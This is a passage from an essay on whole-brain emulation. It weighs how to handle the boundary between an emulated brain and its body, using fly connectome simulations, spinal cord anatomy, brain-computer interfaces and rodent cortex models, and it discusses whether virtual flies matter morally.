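Ending the fly model at the neck had little effect on simulated feeding, because the feeding circuit begins and ends in the head. The same reasoning suggests that a human brain modelled alone would keep most of its circuitry for moving the eyes, making facial expressions and chewing. It would keep only part of its circuitry for speech, because the motor neurons of the tongue, lips and larynx are in the brain stem but those of the breathing muscles are in the spinal cord. Even talking would therefore need a substitute for the missing spinal circuitry.

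The ascending tracts of the spinal cord would be hard to imitate. Some of their fibres run directly from the skin to the brain stem, but others start from cells in the cord that have already combined and filtered the signal. To reproduce the input from those cells, a builder would have to simulate the cord's processing as well as the sensation. The fly's ascending neurons pose the same problem.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that spinal neurons also learn and that the circuits for standing and stepping are flexible. A person emulated without a spinal cord would therefore lose some learned control of the body. They suggest scanning one generic cord and attaching it to every emulated brain. The brain and cord might be able to adapt to each other, but this could take months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. They doubt that this would threaten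 personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people, but think it would severely limit the emulation's usefulness.

Leaving out the human spinal cord would also save very little. The cord weighs 2.5% as much as the brain and has about 13.5 million neurons, around one for every 10,000 in the brain. In the fly, by contrast, the nerve cord contains about one in eight of the neurons in the central nervous system. A human project would have a better reason to leave out the cord if it had only a brain to work with, so the choice may be made when the tissue is preserved, long before anyone builds a model.

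#### Cutting at the nerve roots

If an emulation includes the spinal cord, most of its inputs and outputs correspond to physical quantities, such as pressure on a patch of skin or the pull of a muscle. The builder still has to decide how fast each fibre fires. In MaleCNS, the leg reflex disappeared when the sensors' maximum firing rate was 100 Hz instead of 200 Hz. A twofold error in a human model could likewise eliminate a reflex, or make a light touch produce the activity of a hard one. Physiologists can record from single sensory fibres in awake people, so at least some of these rates are measurable.

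This cut still leaves out neurons outside the brain and spinal cord. Sandberg and Bostrom mention the retina and the ganglia that help control the organs. The retina is especially important because it processes an image before sending it along the optic nerve. Fly builders whose maps lacked the first layer of the visual system replaced it with a separate model trained to detect motion. If a human project did the same, part of what the emulated person saw would depend on how someone had trained the artificial retina.

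#### Simulating the whole body

Simulating a whole body removes the need to set the firing of nerves by hand, but it requires a model of every organ that drives a nerve. The gut alone has its own network of neurons, which is larger than the spinal cord's. Sandberg and Bostrom think fairly simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones could give the brain realistic feedback about exertion and hunger.

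The animal simulations provide almost no evidence about this, since none of their bodies has working organs. The closest result comes from modWorm, where the defecation neuron AVL had no gut to act on and may have disturbed the worm's crawling. If that effect is real, keeping a missing organ's neurons could be worse than removing them along with the organ.

### The case for a small interface

Eon's comparison with driving a car is an argument for reading only a few command signals and leaving the limbs to trained controllers. For humans, devices that people already use provide better evidence than a fly video. Zanichelli and colleagues compare embodiment to brain-computer interfaces and cochlear implants. They describe three people with quadriplegia who have a Neuralink implant with 1,024 electrodes. Its users have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits a second, equivalent to eight yes-or-no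 choices. Independent use recently averaged 6.5 hours a day.

These users show that a person can act through a very narrow output, but not that a person could live with equally narrow input, because their brains still receive sight, hearing, hormones and signals from the organs. Their brains can also change with practice, whereas the simulated flies had fixed connections between brain and legs, so their builders had to do all the adjusting.

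The Carboncopies Foundation, which has criticized Eon, allows that steering a body through a ready-made controller may be acceptable for an uploaded human, provided the emulation preserves what people care about more, such as thoughts, memory, emotion and conscious experience. A small interface also avoids the need to match hundreds of muscles to their motor neurons, and the controller and the emulated person could learn to work together.

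### The case for anatomically faithful inputs and outputs

Ready-made controllers can hide faults in the brain model. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a body programmed to balance and walk can turn chaotic signals from that model into normal-looking steps. In a human emulation, such hidden faults would be a more serious problem in speech than in walking.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. A speech decoder trained on recordings of a person might similarly turn disordered brain activity into fluent, familiar-sounding sentences. If someone asked the emulation whether it was in pain, the decoder might supply part of the answer. This is an inference, since no source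 discusses such a decoder. Sending motor neuron spikes to a physical model of the tongue, lips and larynx would reduce the risk, because that model contains no information about what the person would usually say.

Controllers also limit what an emulation can learn. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* requires an upload to do everything the original could and to respond to new situations as the original would. An emulated person whose body could only adjust movements stored in a controller might never learn to swim or play an instrument.

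For inputs, the main argument is that the body affects the brain continuously. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter on embodiment in neuroscience and AI, argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain works and that models of real brains would benefit from including it. The fly's local loops between the senses and muscles of each body part fit that view. Anatomical inputs are also easier to check, because a builder can compare the firing of a simulated nerve fibre with a recording from a real one. No such recording exists for an arbitrary code that an artificial network learned during training.

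So far, though, outputs that follow the anatomy closely have worked worse than less faithful ones. Muñoz Arias's fly walked only with a ready-made controller. A correct list of connections to the muscles isn't enough if their strengths and timing are wrong. Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* describes the general choice as a trade-off between a model's performance and the costs of collecting its data and running it.

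Spinal injuries and brain implants suggest that people can tolerate simplified motor output, while deprivation studies suggest that poor sensory input harms them. A reasonable early design might therefore give an emulated person realistic senses and a simple way to move. This design would still have a drawback, because the brain uses its own motor commands to predict sensations. If a controller moved the arm differently from the way the brain intended, the resulting sensations would not match the prediction.

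### Where the analogy with humans fails

Most of the fly models have fixed connections, and the few that learn do so only in the memory centre. None of the models described here has homeostasis, the adjustments by which neurons return towards their usual activity after their input changes. If a builder removes a leg from such a model, the neurons that depended on it receive less input, and the network never compensates.

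After an amputation, many people still feel the missing limb, often painfully. Researchers disagree about how far the brain's map of the body reorganises, and about how much of the pain begins in the severed nerves rather than the brain. The proposed causes include spontaneous firing in the cut nerve and changes in synapses and in how excitable neurons are. A simulation leaves out all of these if its network is fixed and the cut nerve sends no signals.

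A simple illustration shows what homeostasis could do. Suppose a neuron in the brain receives an input $x_{\text{hand}}$ from the hand and a weaker one $x_{\text{face}}$ from the face:

$$r = g\,(x_{\text{hand}} + x_{\text{face}}), \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = \eta\,(r^{*} - r)$$

The neuron fires at rate $r$, and its sensitivity $g$ rises whenever $r$ is below the usual rate $r^{*}$. The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly $g$ adjusts. In this example, $r^{*}$ is 4 Hz, the top of the 0.5 to 4 Hz range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for typical baseline rates in human cortex and hippocampus. Before the amputation, the hand supplies 3.2 Hz, the face supplies 0.8 Hz, and $g$ is 1.

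Losing the hand lowers the neuron's firing rate to 0.8 Hz, where it stays in a fixed model. With homeostasis, $g$ rises to 5 and the rate returns to 4 Hz. The face now affects the neuron five times as strongly as before, but neurons further along may still respond as if the signal came from the hand. This shows how a network that adapts can produce false sensations where a fixed one produces only weaker activity, though it is not a tested theory of phantom pain.

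Good behaviour in a fly model is no evidence that the same cut between nervous system and body would be harmless to an emulated person. This conclusion follows from how the fly simulations work, though it does not appear in any source about them. The models cannot undergo the changes that might cause harm, and their builders measure movement, which might look normal even if those changes did occur.

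A fixed network that cannot stand in its simulated body also cannot learn to. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that newly started human emulations may need time and effort to learn to use unfamiliar bodies, and plasticity would give them a chance to do so. The fly's failure to walk is therefore weak evidence that a human emulation would remain unable to walk. Fixed models can underestimate both the damage a cut does and how well a brain might recover from it.

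The time scales also differ. Minnick and colleagues gave each simulated fly 20 seconds in an arena, while the deprivation effects that Sandberg and Bostrom cite take days to appear. Three days is about 13,000 times as long as 20 seconds.

Flies also depend less than humans on learning and on the brain. Mineault notes that fly brains differ little between animals and that their function depends on wiring, whereas much of the function of mammalian cortex depends on learning. Headless flies can walk when experimenters activate the right neurons, but people with a completely severed spinal cord generally cannot walk unaided. Some fibres from the human cortex also connect directly to the motor neurons that control the fingers. A few commands for speed and direction therefore probably capture less of human movement than of fly movement.

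#### Evidence from mammalian cortex

Models of rodent cortex may be a better guide to what a mammalian brain needs at its boundary. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two such models. Each covers only a piece of cortex, so it needs a substitute for the rest of the brain.

The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. The team injected noisy input into the neurons to compensate for missing excitatory synapses from outside the model, and adjusted the noise until the activity resembled a living animal's. The Allen Institute modelled about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones so that the detailed neurons at the edge would not behave oddly. A separate module imitated signals from the thalamus, which relays visual information to the cortex.

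Both teams replaced missing input, whereas most builders of fly simulations leave it silent. The Allen model also shows how a boundary problem can go unnoticed. Its developers checked firing rates and responses to moving patterns against recordings from mice. Researchers later compared the pattern of electrical currents across the cortex and found a mismatch, which they reduced by changing connection strengths and adding feedback connections. A human emulation could similarly pass its developers' tests and still have a problem that they had not thought to test for.

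These cuts go through the cortex, so the missing partners are mostly other brain cells, not skin or muscle. Neither model shows what would happen to a complete brain without a body, and no human simulation can show this yet. The largest one that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 86 billion neurons, but its developers inferred the connections from brain scans instead of mapping synapses.

### Whether virtual flies matter morally

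Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that virtual animals might avoid some of the controversy over animal testing, but added that concern for animal welfare might one day extend to emulated animals. In 2026, some people began to express that concern about simulated flies.

In the announcement that Eon had uploaded a fly, Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, that the company takes seriously the possibility that the fly has experiences, and that it was working to give the fly a "rich environment, not just a test box". He argued that anyone who builds this technology has to care about the beings they create.

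A richer environment would help the fly only if its details reached and affected the brain model. Since vision has little influence in Eon's system and the model stores no memories, more varied scenery would change little in the network. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a convincing environment may be needed only where the lasting mental health of an emulated person or other mammal depends on it.

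The worry became more public in September, after the release of MaleCNS led to a wave of online demonstrations in which people had the simulated fly play video games, trade cryptocurrency and watch short videos. Mineault reports that one Reddit user suggested the virtual fly was being tortured. He replies that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that nobody is tormenting them.

Mineault's technical argument is that the connectome contributes little to many of the demonstrations. This is a good reason not to take a fly playing a game as a sign of an inner life. It is weaker as proof that the network has no experience, because the neurons run whether or not they control the game. Andregg gives no positive evidence that the fly feels anything. The disagreement therefore depends on what consciousness requires, which neither the connectome nor the video can settle.

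Some features of the models would matter under particular views of consciousness. If experience requires continuous activity in the brain, networks that are silent until someone stimulates them are poor candidates for it. If it requires a body that the brain senses and controls, most of the demonstrations lack one too. If the right pattern of connections and spikes is enough, adding or removing a walking controller makes no difference, and what matters is how closely the simplified neurons match real ones.

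On that last view, the first experiments to examine would be those that use punishment. Asis, for example, punished a simulated fly by stimulating its dopamine neurons directly. The fly later avoided the odour, but that cannot show whether the training felt like anything, because a rule that weakens synapses would produce the same avoidance whether or not it did.
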